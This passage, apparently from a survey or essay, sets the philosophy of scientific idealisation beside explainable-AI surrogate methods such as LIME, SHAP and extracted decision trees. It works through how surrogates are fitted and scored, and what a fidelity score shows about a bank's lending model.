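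Rice therefore treats the whole model as a distortion and justifies it instead by *universality*. Very different systems sometimes show the same large-scale behaviour because most of their details do not affect it. If a model and its target both belong to a class of such systems, scientists can learn from the model how the behaviour depends on a few factors, even though the model misrepresents the underlying process.

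A defender of the standard view can reasonably reply that, for the question of why the ducks dive when they do, the accurate part of the model may be separable after all. The biologists took the currents and the energy costs from observations, and the best schedule depends on those. The false assumptions concern how the population arrived at that schedule. Rice's other main example, the infinite systems in the physics of phase transitions, is weaker than it looked in 2018, given the arguments that a large finite system is enough. Still, the cancelling errors at 1,026 K support Rice on a small scale. The harm one distortion does can depend on which others are present, and a modeller who examines them one at a time may miss this.

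### Whether anyone has to undo an idealisation

McMullin's test also assumes that modellers can put back what they took out. Knuuttila and Morgan (2019), in *Deidealization*, argue that scientists seldom start with the whole of reality and subtract from it. They often start with a simple model, so there are no earlier subtractions to reverse.

Their examples come from economics. An economist who wants to restore the causes that a model leaves out may find that there are too many to list, that they depend on one another, or that adding them changes how the existing parts behave. Causes that are each small enough to ignore may have a large combined effect. The mathematical form is another obstacle, because the equations depend on some of the assumptions and the model doesn't work without them.

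Idealised concepts can be just as hard to make realistic. In 1921 the economist Frank Knight described an ideal economic agent with perfect knowledge and perfect foresight. To make this agent realistic, an economist would have to give it the power to reason as well as some ignorance. Knight distinguished risks, to which people can attach probabilities, from genuine uncertainty, to which they cannot, and he later said that his ideal agent was a slot machine with no intelligence. Finally, a model that works in one place may need different changes in another. Field experiments on poverty, for example, often succeed at one site and then disappoint at the next. Knuuttila and Morgan conclude that de-idealisation is a creative part of modelling and usually produces a new model.

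Luo and Chua accept most of this. If de-idealisation meant returning to the full description of a system, nobody could do it, because nobody has one. They propose a weaker, more piecemeal version, in which scientists show that a model is close, in the respects that matter for its use, to something they have reason to think is more realistic, even if that is also idealised.

The gas equations are the neatest case, because the less idealised model becomes the more idealised one as *a* and *b* go to zero. But models that are built quite differently can also support an idealised one. The first models of black holes assumed perfect symmetry, and physicists long suspected that this assumption produced the singularities in them, where the theory breaks down. In the 1960s Roger Penrose and Stephen Hawking proved that singularities arise under much more general conditions. Their proofs used a different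 mathematical definition of a singularity and did not relax the symmetry step by step.

Luo and Chua also count a history of improving agreement with measurements as justification. Newton's theory at first seemed to predict only half the observed rate at which the Moon's orbit turns. Alexis Clairaut then carried the calculation to the next order of approximation, and this removed the discrepancy. Their case of the Ising model, a grid of tiny magnets that physicists also use to study fluids, is less impressive. In 1964 the model gave a value of 5.2 for a quantity that experiments put at about 4.2, while the older theories gave 3. The model's error was about 1.0, compared with 1.2 for the older theories, so this case depends on the closer agreement that later refinements brought.

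The two papers are therefore less opposed than their titles suggest. Knuuttila and Morgan show that modellers can rarely reverse an idealisation, and Luo and Chua reply that checking an idealisation does not require reversing it. Luo and Chua disagree more sharply with Potochnik, who has written that scientists leave their idealisations unchecked and put little effort into controlling them. Luo and Chua think she is right only about complete checks. This seems fair, because scientists have to establish that a pattern is really present in a phenomenon, and they can do so only by comparing the model with something else.

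### Whether understanding requires truth

If false assumptions help scientists understand the world, understanding may not require truth, as Catherine Elgin has argued since 2004 under the title "True Enough". She calls the useful falsehoods "felicitous" and holds that a statement need only be close enough to the truth for the error to be negligible. How close depends on how the statement is used. As Potochnik explains the view, the claim that gas molecules never interact is true enough as an assumption behind the ideal gas law, but would not be as the central claim of a theory of gases.

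Other philosophers tie understanding more closely to truth. In a 2017 book, Kareem Khalifa argues that to understand something is to have an approximately true explanation of it, and that the explanation improves as it cites more of the factors that made a difference. The epistemologist Jonathan Kvanvig allows false beliefs, but only about peripheral matters.

Sullivan and Khalifa go further and argue that the false part of an idealisation contributes only convenience. They say it makes a calculation easier or a feature more noticeable, but a more accurate model would give the same information with more work, as the virial expansion does for gases. They add that the idealisation is informative only where it agrees with the more accurate model. If the interaction terms had not dropped out of the expansion, relying on the ideal gas law would have led us to ignore them by mistake.

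They make the same case about Thomas Schelling's model of segregation. Schelling placed two types of agent on a checkerboard and let each one move if fewer than 30% of its neighbours were of its own type. The board ended up segregated, even though the rule did not require it. Later researchers replaced the invented preference with preferences from surveys and found that such preferences contribute to segregation in real cities. If they had found that segregation came entirely from racist institutions and prejudice, nobody would think Schelling had discovered one of its causes.

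Sullivan and Khalifa argue that a simple model's distortions don't gain value as knowledge just because many people would never have grasped the point without the model. They give the absurd example of people who can accept that Einstein's IQ is irrelevant to gases only by pretending that the molecules are a community that has banished Einstein. The pretence leads these people to a truth, but we would hardly credit it with any value as knowledge. Sullivan and Khalifa suspect that their opponents confuse understanding a phenomenon with what they call *legibility*, which is how easily people can understand the model itself, and which can be high even for crackpot theories.

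Potochnik replies in *Abandoning Veritism* that scientists keep idealised explanations when more accurate ones are available because extra accuracy can hide the pattern. (Veritism is the view that explanations have to be true, or nearly so.) The ideal gas law covers many gases with one relation, while the van der Waals equation needs different constants for each gas. Similarly, game theory explains cooperation among both bacteria and governments by assuming that successful strategies spread. Adding the genetics would make the explanation more accurate for bacteria, but it would no longer apply to governments.

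Potochnik grants that an idealised model can be true of the pattern. She denies that this rescues veritism, because scientists want to explain the phenomenon, and the idealising assumptions are false of it. She agrees that explanations need some standard of accuracy. The remaining dispute is largely about whether simplicity is part of understanding or an aid to it. Sullivan and Khalifa are right, however, that readers may learn nothing about a model's target even when the model is easy to read.

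### What each account would require of a surrogate

These accounts are about models of nature and society, though Fleisher, Sullivan and Páez have each applied some of the ideas to explainable AI. The accounts lead to quite different requirements when applied to the lending model.

On McMullin's view, the bank's staff would have to add detail to the surrogate and check whether their conclusions change. Suppose they first fit it to income alone, and it adds 5 points for every £1,000. When they include debts, the figure falls to 3 because applicants with higher incomes also owed less, so the first figure was a product of the simplification. If they then let the line flatten above £60,000 and the figure for lower incomes stays at 3, leaving out the flattening was harmless for applicants earning less than £60,000.

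Whether a distortion passes Strevens's test depends on the individual decision. Suppose the lending model also uses how long an applicant has lived at the same address, and that this can never change the score by more than 4 points. If approval requires 400 points, an applicant with 390 would be refused either way, so a surrogate used to explain that refusal may ignore the address. For an applicant with 398 points, the address may change the outcome. The same surrogate, with the same fidelity score, would then be justified for the first applicant but not the second.

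Under Weisberg's third kind of idealisation, the bank could keep a decision tree to predict who is approved and a weighted sum to work out how much more income someone needs, even if the two sometimes disagree. This would be a poor justification for keeping several explanations of one refusal and giving out whichever is most convenient.

For Potochnik, whether a distortion is justified would depend on what the surrogate is for. A compliance officer checking whether a lending model gives men and women with the same finances the same scores could use a surrogate that treats income crudely, even though income strongly affects the outcome. But any difference the surrogate shows between men and women would also have to appear in the lending model's own scores.

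Rice's objection is a reason not to single out one branch of a decision tree as the accurate part. The staff can test how the lending model's output changes when an input changes. To extend the results to untested inputs, they would need a reason to expect the tree and the lending model to keep agreeing even though they work so differently, and a high fidelity score does not provide one. Sullivan and Khalifa would add that a patient enough person could have learned anything true the surrogate reveals about the lending model by studying that model directly.

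Surrogates are in one respect easier to check than models of nature. Nobody has a complete description of a gas or an economy, which is why Luo and Chua settle for comparisons with other imperfect models. But the developer of a neural network often has a complete description of it, in a file that lists every weight, along with the exact rules for combining them. The developer can change one input or weight and leave everything else as it was. Knuuttila and Morgan's worry that there is no full original to return to does not apply in such cases.

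The bank may not benefit from this, since it bought the software and may see only the outputs. The file is of limited use even to the developer. The developer could follow Strevens's procedure literally, deleting weights one at a time and keeping those whose removal would turn a refusal into an approval. This would produce a shorter list of weights, but the developer still wouldn't know how any of them relates to income, debts or postcode.

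## How a surrogate is fitted and scored

The bank cannot open the lending model, but it can run as many made-up applications through it as it likes, and fitting a surrogate takes nothing more. The staff choose a set of inputs, record the black box's output for each, and pick a family *G* of models that people can read. They then search the family for the model *g* that minimises

L(f, g) + λΩ(g)

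Here the loss *L* measures how far *g* and *f* disagree on the chosen inputs, and Ω measures the complexity of *g*, for instance by counting its rules or branches. The number λ sets how much fidelity the modeller will give up for a simpler model. *Context-Adaptive Inference* (Yao, Jia and colleagues, 2026) states the goal of surrogate design in much the same form.

Every part of fitting a surrogate is a choice, including the inputs, so two teams can produce quite different surrogates for the same black box without either making a mistake.

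### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) to explain one output at a time. It describes the case in parts that a person can recognise, such as the words of a text or patches of similar pixels in a picture. The program then

1. makes altered copies of the case by switching random parts off, which means deleting words or greying out patches
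2. runs each copy through the black box and records the output
3. gives each copy a weight that depends on how close it is to the original
4. selects at most *K* parts and fits a weighted sum of them to the recorded outputs.

The loss is a weighted sum of squared errors over the altered copies *z*:

L = Σ π(z) (f(z) − g(z′))², with π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²)

where z′ lists which parts are on in *z*, and *D* is the distance between *z* and the original case *x*. The kernel width σ sets the size of the neighbourhood. A copy at distance σ gets 37% of the weight of the original, and a copy at twice that distance gets under 2%. The complexity penalty is a hard limit, zero for up to *K* parts and infinite for more.

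Ribeiro and colleagues tried LIME on a classifier that sorted online posts into "atheism" and "Christianity" with 94% accuracy on held-out posts. The surrogate gave weight to words like "Posting" and "Host", which come from message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those were in the "atheism" class. Ribeiro and colleagues also deliberately trained the wolf-and-husky classifier badly, using 20 hand-picked pictures, to see whether people would notice. Of 27 graduate students, 12 mentioned snow as a possible clue before seeing LIME's explanations, and 25 did afterwards.

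"Why Should I Trust You?", the paper that introduced LIME, tested its explanations on classifiers whose workings were known. These were trained on product reviews and used at most ten words for any one review. LIME recovered over 90% of those words on average. This is encouraging, but the classifiers were simple enough to read without LIME.

### A local fit by hand

The effect of the neighbourhood is easiest to see with one input variable. Let the black box be f(x) = x³ and the case be x = 1, where the curve's slope is 3. We sample inputs evenly between 1 − h and 1 + h, weight them equally, and fit a straight line by least squares.

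Writing u = x − 1 gives

x³ = 1 + 3u + 3u² + u³

The slope of the best line is the covariance of x³ with *u*, divided by the variance of *u*. The constant and the u² term add nothing to the covariance, because they are the same on both sides of the case. The average of u² is h²/3 and the average of u⁴ is h⁴/5, so

slope = 3 + (h⁴/5)/(h²/3) = 3 + 3h²/5

The line's value at x = 1 is the average of x³ over the samples, which is 1 + h². Its fidelity over the same samples is

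R² = (slope² × h²/3) / (3h² + 2h⁴ + h⁶/7)

| Half-width *h* | Slope | Line's value at x = 1 (true value 1) | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.01 | 1.01 | 0.997 |
| 0.5 | 3.15 | 1.25 | 0.94 |
| 1 | 3.60 | 2 | 0.84 |
| 2 | 5.40 | 5 | 0.73 |
| 10 | 63 | 101 | 0.81 |

In the best straight-line explanation of this black box at this point, the output rises by 3.15 per unit for one neighbourhood and by 5.4 for another.

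R² is not a reliable guide for choosing the neighbourhood. It falls as the neighbourhood widens, then rises again because the curve climbs so far over a very wide range that a steep line captures most of the variation. With a half-width of 10, the line's slope is 21 times the curve's true slope at x = 1, yet its R² is higher than with a half-width of 2.

### SHAP as a differently weighted fit

SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) takes the gap between the black box's output for one case and its average output, and divides it among the features. It uses Shapley values, which come from a rule in game theory for sharing a payoff among players. Suppose the lending model's average score is 420 and our applicant scores 390. If we knew only the applicant's income, we would expect a score of 390, and if we knew only the debts, we would expect 410. When we learn the income first, it accounts for all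 30 points of the drop and the debts for none. When we learn the debts first, they account for 10 points and income for 20. Averaging over the two orders gives 25 points to income and 5 to debts.

These values look unlike anything LIME produces, but Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, proved that LIME's regression yields them exactly if we drop the complexity penalty and change the weights. With *M* features, a copy that has *k* of them switched on gets the weight

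(M − 1) / [C(M, k) × k × (M − k)]

where C(M, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* features out of *M*. With four features, a copy with one or three switched on has a weight of 0.25, and a copy with two has 0.125. The weight is infinite for the copies with none or all four on, which forces the surrogate to match the black box exactly on those two. LIME's weights instead favour copies that resemble the original. According to *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016), the two weightings also divide non-linear effects among the features quite differently.

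Twenty features allow more than a million on-off combinations, so programs sample some of them and accept the resulting error. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that the quality of the result is also limited by the rule for what the black box should return when a feature is "off". A rule is needed because a feature such as income can't just be deleted from an application form.

### No fit is best for every neighbourhood

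Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022) showed in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* that eight popular explanation methods, including LIME and SHAP, all fit a linear model to the black box near a given case. The methods differ only in the neighbourhood and the loss they use. Four alter the input and measure how the output changes, and the other four use gradients, the rates at which the output changes with each input. The simplest gradient method is equivalent to a fit in a neighbourhood that shrinks to zero, which for x³ at x = 1 gives a slope of 3.

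They also proved what they call a no free lunch theorem. For any explanation that fits well in one neighbourhood, there is another neighbourhood in which its largest error is at least *d*, the smallest worst-case error that any model in the simple family can achieve over all inputs. If the simple family is straight lines and the function is x³ on the inputs from −1 to 3, *d* is about 6.6, so every line is off by at least that much somewhere.

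In the table, the line fitted at half-width 0.5 has an R² of 0.94 on samples from that neighbourhood, but only 0.34 on samples from half-width 2. The line fitted at half-width 2 has an R² of 0.73 on its own neighbourhood and −15.6 on the narrower one, where always predicting the average output would be far more accurate.

The theorem only guarantees that a bad neighbourhood exists, and it may be one that nobody cares about. Han and colleagues' experiments are more worrying in practice. They trained neural networks to predict life expectancy from World Health Organization data and explained the outputs with seven of the methods. They then altered the features that each method ranked as least important and scored the method by how little the output changed. When they set the features to zero, LIME, SHAP and the other methods that scale or switch off features did best. When they added random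 noise instead, plain and smoothed gradients did best. The pattern also held for a dataset of home-equity credit applications. An evaluator can therefore largely decide which method scores best by choosing how to alter the inputs.

The methods can disagree even where a black box is linear, as the lending model is for incomes below £60,000. For our applicant on £30,000, a gradient method returns the slope of 3 points per £1,000, while a method that sets income to zero returns 3 × 30 = 90 points. Both numbers are correct, but an applicant considering a raise needs the slope.

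*Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) gives another theoretical reason to state the neighbourhood. It calls an explanation informative if it leaves a less complex set of candidate black boxes than the output alone does. It proves that the exact slope at a single point is uninformative if we know only that the black box is a smooth function. A slope of 3 at x = 1 fits x³, the straight line 3x − 2 and any number of more erratic curves. The slope can become informative if the developer vouches that the black box's slope changes only gradually, or that the explanation holds throughout a stated region. SHAP values are similarly uninformative about decision trees in general, but informative about shallow ones.

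### Extracting a decision tree

Compliance officers and auditors usually want to know about more than one applicant, which calls for a global surrogate. Modellers often use a decision tree for this, but each split divides the cases, so the splits near the bottom rest on only a few.

Craven and Shavlik's algorithm, TREPAN, avoids the shortage by querying the neural network. It considers at least 1,000 cases before it chooses a split. If too few of the training cases satisfy all the conditions higher up the branch, it makes up more and has the network label them. It also decides where to grow the tree next by computing, for each node *n*,

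reach(n) × (1 − fidelity(n))

where reach is the share of cases that arrive at the node and fidelity is the tree's agreement with the network on those cases. A node that 30% of loan applicants reach, with 90% agreement, scores 0.03. One that 5% reach, with 60% agreement, scores 0.02, so TREPAN would expand the busier node first even though the tree does better there.

The extracted trees had at most 15 internal nodes, and their fidelity on four tasks ranged from 85.7% to 95.9%. They were also more accurate than trees that two standard algorithms grew directly from the data. On the heart-disease records, the extracted tree was about seven percentage points more accurate than the better standard tree. In Eshbaugh's insurance example, by contrast, the simple model did better when fitted directly to the data.

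TREPAN generates cases by drawing each feature separately, so it may well query the network about an impossible case, such as a 19-year-old with 30 years of credit history. Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017), in *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction*, instead draw cases from clusters fitted to the real ones, which preserves some of the links between features. At each split they draw new cases that satisfy the conditions leading to it. They proved that with enough samples the extracted tree approaches the one that the same procedure would grow from unlimited data.

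Their main example was a random forest, a large set of decision trees that vote, which predicted the risk of type 2 diabetes from 384 features of patients' records. They scored it by F1, which combines the share of flagged patients who have the disease with the share of patients with the disease who are flagged. A perfect score is 1, and the forest scored 0.24. About 12% of the patients had diabetes, so flagging everybody would score about 0.21. But a surrogate is meant to match the forest, however well or badly the forest predicts, and their trees matched it better than the trees from two older algorithms at every size they tried. They then compared their method with one of these algorithms, CART, on twelve other combinations of dataset and model, and theirs had higher fidelity every time, though often narrowly. For a forest trained on breast-cancer data, their tree's F1 against the forest's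 own outputs was 0.957, compared with 0.945 for CART.

Bastani and colleagues also tested whether people could read the result. They gave 46 graduate students with a background in machine learning a 31-node tree and a shorter list of if-then-else rules, both extracted from the diabetes forest. The students answered questions more accurately with the tree (p = 0.02). One question about the rule list required them to notice that only the first three rules mattered for patients on arthritis medication, and 65% got it right, compared with 91% for the matching question about the tree. Four of the questions could also be answered using the forest, and the tree matched the forest's answer on all four, while the rule list matched it on three.

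One odd branch of the tree rated patients over 50 with high cholesterol as *low* risk if they also had a diagnosis such as a fungal nail infection. A physician saw no medical connection and suggested that these patients had recently visited a doctor, who might have helped them to lower their risk. The pattern appeared in both the forest and the data, so the branch reflected a real fault in the forest.

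Some splits in an extracted tree would change if the extraction were run again, and a reader with only one tree cannot tell which ones. When Bastani and colleagues extracted ten trees from the same forest, using 2,000 samples per split, pairs of trees shared on average only 52% of their corresponding nodes. With 20,000 samples per split, the figure rose to 67%.

Both algorithms are also greedy. They pick the best split at each step and never revise earlier ones, so a better tree of the same size may exist. Vidal and Ferry (2026), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, count greedy tree-growing and local explanation methods among the heuristics that modellers should compare with known optima where they can. A more recent algorithm in the TREPAN line, from *Extracting PAC Decision Trees from Black Box Binary Classifiers* (2024), calculates how many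 examples it needs for a statistical guarantee on the tree's error. It has been used to look for gender bias in language models based on BERT, an early Google model.

### The usual scores and their inputs

Most evaluations use one of a few scores, usually on inputs that the modeller kept out of the fitting.

| Score | Definition | Usual inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement rate | Share of cases where g(x) = f(x) | Real cases kept back for testing |
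| Fidelity at a leaf | Agreement rate within one leaf of a tree | Cases that reach that leaf |
| R² | 1 − Σ(f − g)² / Σ(f − average of f)² | Real cases for a global surrogate, new samples near the case for a local one |
| Local error (RMSE) | Square root of the average of (f − g)² | New samples near the case |

Holding inputs back from fitting matters because a surrogate can match the samples it was fitted to and little else. Han and colleagues wrote in 2022 that, as far as they knew, implementations of LIME did not do this. Newer work often does. *ABLE* (2025), for example, computes R² on a separate set of points from the neighbourhood, but it draws each rival method's points from that method's own neighbourhood. The scores therefore measure how well each method does there, and as the cubic shows, a higher R² in one neighbourhood than in another need not mean a better explanation.

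An overall score can also hide a group of cases on which the surrogate is much less faithful. If a tree agrees with the lending model on 96% of the four-fifths of applicants who end in one leaf, and on 66% of the rest, its overall fidelity is 90%. The 66% is more useful to an applicant in the second group, and it is the figure that *ReasonX* (2026), a tool for querying decision trees, attaches to the leaf.

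Finally, an agreement rate counts every disagreement equally. In *Interpretability via Model Extraction* (2017), Bastani and colleagues extracted two trees from a program that balances a pole on a moving cart. One tree chose the same move as the program in 86.8% of test cases and the other in 83.8%. When the trees did the balancing themselves, the first earned an estimated reward of 190 and the second 35.6, compared with 200 for the program, so some disagreements evidently reduced the reward far more than others.

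### Local fidelity as measured in 2025 and 2026

Shrestha, Dubey and Liu (2025), in *Beyond Linear Surrogates*, measured the local error of three methods on five datasets at six kernel widths. LIME fits a linear model to samples from the whole feature space, weighted by closeness. LEMON also fits a linear model, but draws its samples directly from the neighbourhood. Their own method, HF-LIME, samples as LEMON does but fits a piecewise linear model, which can bend where the pieces meet. The table gives the average error, measured on 50,000 new samples, for a neural network that classified wines. The network's outputs are probabilities.

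| Kernel width | LIME | LEMON | HF-LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.064 | 0.007 | 0.008 |
| 0.5 | 0.219 | 0.142 | 0.051 |
| 1.0 | 0.262 | 0.205 | 0.106 |
| 2.7 (LIME's default here) | 0.499 | 0.273 | 0.202 |
| 4.0 | 0.811 | 0.339 | 0.203 |

Since probabilities lie between 0 and 1, a surrogate that always predicted 0.5 could never have an error above 0.5. LIME's error is no lower than that at its default width, and much higher at a width of 4.0. On a breast-cancer dataset, its error at the default width was 0.985. The default width grows with the number of features, and Shrestha and colleagues argue that it is too wide to count as local.

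LIME's error usually grew with the width, but for one classifier of liver patients it peaked at a width of 0.3 and fell almost to zero at 4.0.

Across all the tests, HF-LIME's error was on average 65% lower than LIME's and 32% lower than LEMON's. LEMON's error was 47% lower than LIME's. Both fit linear models, so much of LIME's error seems to come from its sampling rather than from the linearity of its surrogates. The comparison somewhat favours HF-LIME and LEMON, because the test points came from the same kind of sampling that they use for fitting.

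Other recent results are similar. *SymTorch* (2026) replaced LIME's weighted sum with short formulas found by automatic search, which matched neural networks much more closely on eight datasets, though at only five points in each. *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (2026) ran LIME repeatedly on scanned documents and found that the method of dividing the page into patches affected the consistency of the explanations more than any other setting. Standard patches break lines of text into many irregular fragments, which leaves LIME with more weights to estimate. Patches that followed the page layout gave more consistent explanations.

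### Fidelity against simplicity

Ribeiro and colleagues called the tension between the two terms of the objective the fidelity-interpretability trade-off. Adding rules or features usually makes a surrogate match the black box more closely but also makes it harder to read. In the pole-balancing example, Bastani and colleagues also extracted a tree with only seven nodes. Its whole policy is to push the cart right exactly when the pole's velocity is at least −0.286 and its angle is at least −0.071. The smaller tree's estimated reward was 152, compared with 190 for the 31-node tree.

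The price of simplicity depends heavily on the family of models. The single straight line fitted to the lending model across all incomes has the wrong slope for every applicant, yet its R² is a respectable 0.80. HF-LIME's family includes the formula

g(x) = 480 − 3 × max(0, 60 − income in thousands of pounds)

which matches the lending model exactly at every income. It has as many terms as the straight line and is only slightly harder to explain to a customer. A modeller who had tried only straight lines might have put the missing 0.20 down to the lending model's complexity.

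The penalty Ω is also only a rough proxy for how easy a surrogate is to understand. Ribeiro and colleagues called it a measure of complexity "as opposed to interpretability", and the students who read the diabetes surrogates did better with the larger one. Nodes and features are easy to count, but finding out whether people understand the result requires a user study. In practice, modellers often set a cap, such as TREPAN's 15 nodes or LIME's *K* words, and accept whatever fidelity is possible under it. Ribeiro and colleagues suggested showing users the estimated fidelity along with each explanation. Yao and colleagues' reporting checklist also includes the neighbourhood, the kernel and how much the explanation changes between random runs.

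## What a fidelity score proves about the black box

Suppose the bank's staff fit a decision tree to the lending model, and the two agree on 95% of test applications. The tree approves a smaller share of women than of men, and none of its branches uses an applicant's age. The staff want to conclude the same about the lending model. The fidelity score gives some support to the conclusion about approval rates, because it limits how far the two models' rates can differ. It is almost no evidence that the lending model ignores age, because two models can agree on nearly every applicant and use different inputs.

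### Averages and rates

Count "approve" as 1 and "refuse" as 0, so that a group's approval rate is the average output over its members. The outputs of *f* and *g* differ by 1 where the models disagree and by 0 elsewhere. If they disagree on a share δ of the group, then

|approval rate of f − approval rate of g| ≤ δ

With two groups, A and B, each rate can be off by its own δ, and the two errors can point in opposite directions. So

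|gap in f − gap in g| ≤ δA + δB

Suppose the tree approves 70% of men and 62% of women, and disagrees with the lending model on 3% of men and 4% of women. The tree's gap is 8 percentage points, so the lending model's gap is between 1 and 15 points. The staff can conclude that the lending model approves a larger share of men, but not how much larger. If the disagreement were 5% in each group, the range would be −2 to 18 points, and the staff could not tell which group the lending model approves at a higher rate.

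This is the worst case. If the tree wrongly approves as many women as it wrongly refuses, its approval rate for women is exactly right, however many individual decisions it gets wrong.

An overall score gives a much weaker guarantee, because the disagreements may be concentrated in one group. If a group makes up a share *p* of all cases, disagreement within it can be as high as δ/p. At 95% fidelity, a group with 10% of the applicants could contain all the disagreement, and the surrogate and the black box could then differ on half of that group's decisions. The surrogate's approval gap between that group and everyone else could be off by as much as 50 percentage points. For two groups of equal size, the same overall score limits the error in the gap to 10 percentage points.

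If a lending model approves 95% of applicants, a surrogate that approves everybody has a fidelity of 95% but is wrong about every refusal. A bank that wants to explain refusals therefore has to measure fidelity separately on the refused applicants.

Similar limits apply to numerical scores. The averages of *f* and *g* can differ by at most the root mean squared error, which is the standard deviation of *f* multiplied by √(1 − R²). If incomes are spread evenly from zero to £120,000, the lending model's scores have a standard deviation of about 58 points. A surrogate with an R² of 0.99 then gets the average score right to within 5.8 points. For a group that makes up a share *p* of the cases, the limit is 1/√p times as large, or about 18 points for a tenth of the applicants.

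The staff hardly need these bounds. To measure how often the tree disagrees with the lending model about women, they have to run women's applications through the model, which already gives them its approval rate for women. The bounds are more useful to an outsider, such as a regulator who receives the tree and its scores but cannot query the lending model. A regulator in that position should ask for a separate fidelity score for each group.

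### How many queries a score needs

A measured fidelity is an estimate from a sample. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability, limits its error. For *n* independent random queries, the chance that the measured agreement rate is off by ε or more is at most 2e^(−2nε²). Setting this to 5% and solving gives

ε = √(ln 40 / 2n)

which is 4.3 percentage points for 1,000 queries. A measured fidelity of 95% then means a true fidelity of at least 90.7%, with 95% confidence. For 100 queries the margin is 13.6 points. That is also roughly the margin for a group that makes up a tenth of a sample of 1,000, so anyone who wants reliable scores for small groups has to sample those groups more heavily.

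Hoeffding's inequality holds whatever the true rate is, so its margin is wider than necessary when agreement is high. When agreement is near 95%, the usual approximation for percentages gives a margin of about 1.4 percentage points for 1,000 queries. If the models agree on all 1,000, the staff can be 95% confident that they disagree on fewer than 0.3% of all cases.

All these margins assume that the staff draw the queries at random from the population they want to know about and don't use them to fit the surrogate. Using the queries to choose between surrogates is also a form of fitting, so it widens the margin. If the staff score 20 trees on the same 1,000 applications and report the best one, the Hoeffding margin grows to 5.8 points. If a different sort of person starts to apply next year, testing the surrogate on this year's applicants guarantees nothing about its fidelity on next year's,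 however many queries the staff make.

### Reliance on features

Let x₁ be the length of an applicant's credit history and x₂ the applicant's age, both rescaled so that zero is average. Suppose that x₁ has a variance of 1 and that

x₂ = x₁ + noise

where the noise is independent of x₁ and has a variance of 0.01. (Real ages and credit histories do not match this closely.) Let the black box be f = x₁ and the surrogate g = x₂. They differ only by the noise, so

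R² = 1 − 0.01/1 = 0.99

Yet *g* ignores the only input that *f* uses. A regulator who read *g* as a description of *f* would conclude that the bank scores people by age, which may be illegal, even though age has no effect on the score.

The two models also disagree on unfamiliar inputs. For a person of average age with an exceptionally long credit history, say x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 0, the black box returns 3 and the surrogate returns 0, an error 30 times the typical one. The R² of 0.99 came from people whose age and credit history nearly matched, so it provides no evidence about how well the surrogate works for anyone else. As Sullivan recounts, Slack and colleagues showed in 2020 that they could deliberately exploit this limitation to hide a classifier's most important feature from both LIME and SHAP.

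*g* lacks *mechanistic faithfulness*. A surrogate is mechanistically faithful to the extent that the black box actually uses the inputs and steps the surrogate represents it as using. The property needs its own name because "faithfulness" has different meanings in the literature. In *Interpretability and Explainability* (2020), an explanation is faithful if its predictions agree with the black box's. This is fidelity, and by that definition *g* is almost perfectly faithful.

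The staff can still find out which inputs affect the output by changing them one at a time on a test application. The output of *f* changes when they change the credit history but not when they change the age.

Querying a black box cannot show how it computes its output, even if a surrogate matches it on every possible input. For example, a program that calculates (x₁ + x₂) − x₂, where x₂ is the applicant's age, always returns the same value as f = x₁, but it uses the age in its calculation. The applicant has no reason to care about this difference, but it matters to a regulator who has forbidden the bank to process ages.

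### Equally faithful surrogates that disagree

The surrogate g = x₂ is one of many that match this black box closely. Mix the two inputs in any proportion *w*:

g = w·x₁ + (1 − w)·x₂

The error is now the noise multiplied by (1 − w), so R² = 1 − 0.01(1 − w)².

| *w* | Surrogate | R² | Effect of raising x₁ by 1 | Output at x₁ = 3, x₂ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | x₁ (the black box itself) | 1 | +1 | 3 |
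| 0.5 | 0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ | 0.9975 | +0.5 | 1.5 |
| 0 | x₂ | 0.99 | 0 | 0 |
| −1 | −x₁ + 2x₂ | 0.96 | −1 | −3 |

In the last surrogate, a longer credit history lowers the score. The surrogate's R² of 0.96 is higher than many that researchers report for real surrogates.

The statistician Leo Breiman called this kind of multiplicity the *Rashomon effect* in 2001, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of a crime. He was referring to models of the world that predict equally well. Vidal and Ferry regard the effect as an opportunity, because a bank with many equally accurate lending models to choose from can pick the simplest or the fairest. They are right about models that the bank will use to make decisions, but their point does not apply to surrogates. A surrogate describes a lending model that is already fixed, so picking the surrogate that looks fairest would change the description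 without changing any lending decisions.

Engineers have the same problem with surrogates of simulations. *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations* (2026) warns that equally accurate surrogates can attribute one system's behaviour to entirely different inputs. In *Surrogate Modeling and Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Complex Systems*, Saves, Palar and colleagues (2025) object to the standard practice of choosing a surrogate by accuracy alone, and propose also checking whether different surrogates give consistent explanations. This check is sensible because two surrogates that contradict each other about the black box cannot both be right. Agreement is weaker evidence, since surrogates can share an error. If the bank gave several teams the applicants' ages but not their credit histories, all of them would find that age drives the score, even if the bank's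 model actually relied on credit history.

Another approach is to report the whole range of good models. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici's *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (2018) measures how much a model relies on a feature by shuffling that feature among the cases and dividing the new error by the old. A ratio of 1 means no reliance. The paper then finds the lowest and highest ratios among all models of a given type whose error is below some limit. In the example above, the reliance on x₁ is 1 for the surrogate x₂ and 201 for the even mixture, although both have an R² of at least 0.99. With a range this wide, the fit alone cannot show whether the black box uses x₁. If even the lowest ratio were well above 1, every good surrogate of that type would rely on the feature, which would be much better evidence that the black box uses it.

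It is less clear how often this causes trouble on real data. Spieker, Betten and Gotlieb (2026), in *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set*, trained 85 models to predict house prices in California and another 85 to predict the quality of wines. They kept those whose squared error was within 15% of the best, which left 16 house-price models and 27 wine models, and explained each one with LIME and SHAP. The explanations mostly agreed on the most important feature. SHAP ranked different features first in 10% to 12% of the comparisons between two models, and LIME in 3% for houses and under 1% for wines. All 16 house-price models were boosted decision trees, which may partly explain the agreement. Spieker and colleagues could not tell whether one feature really dominated in all the models or LIME failed to show differences between them.

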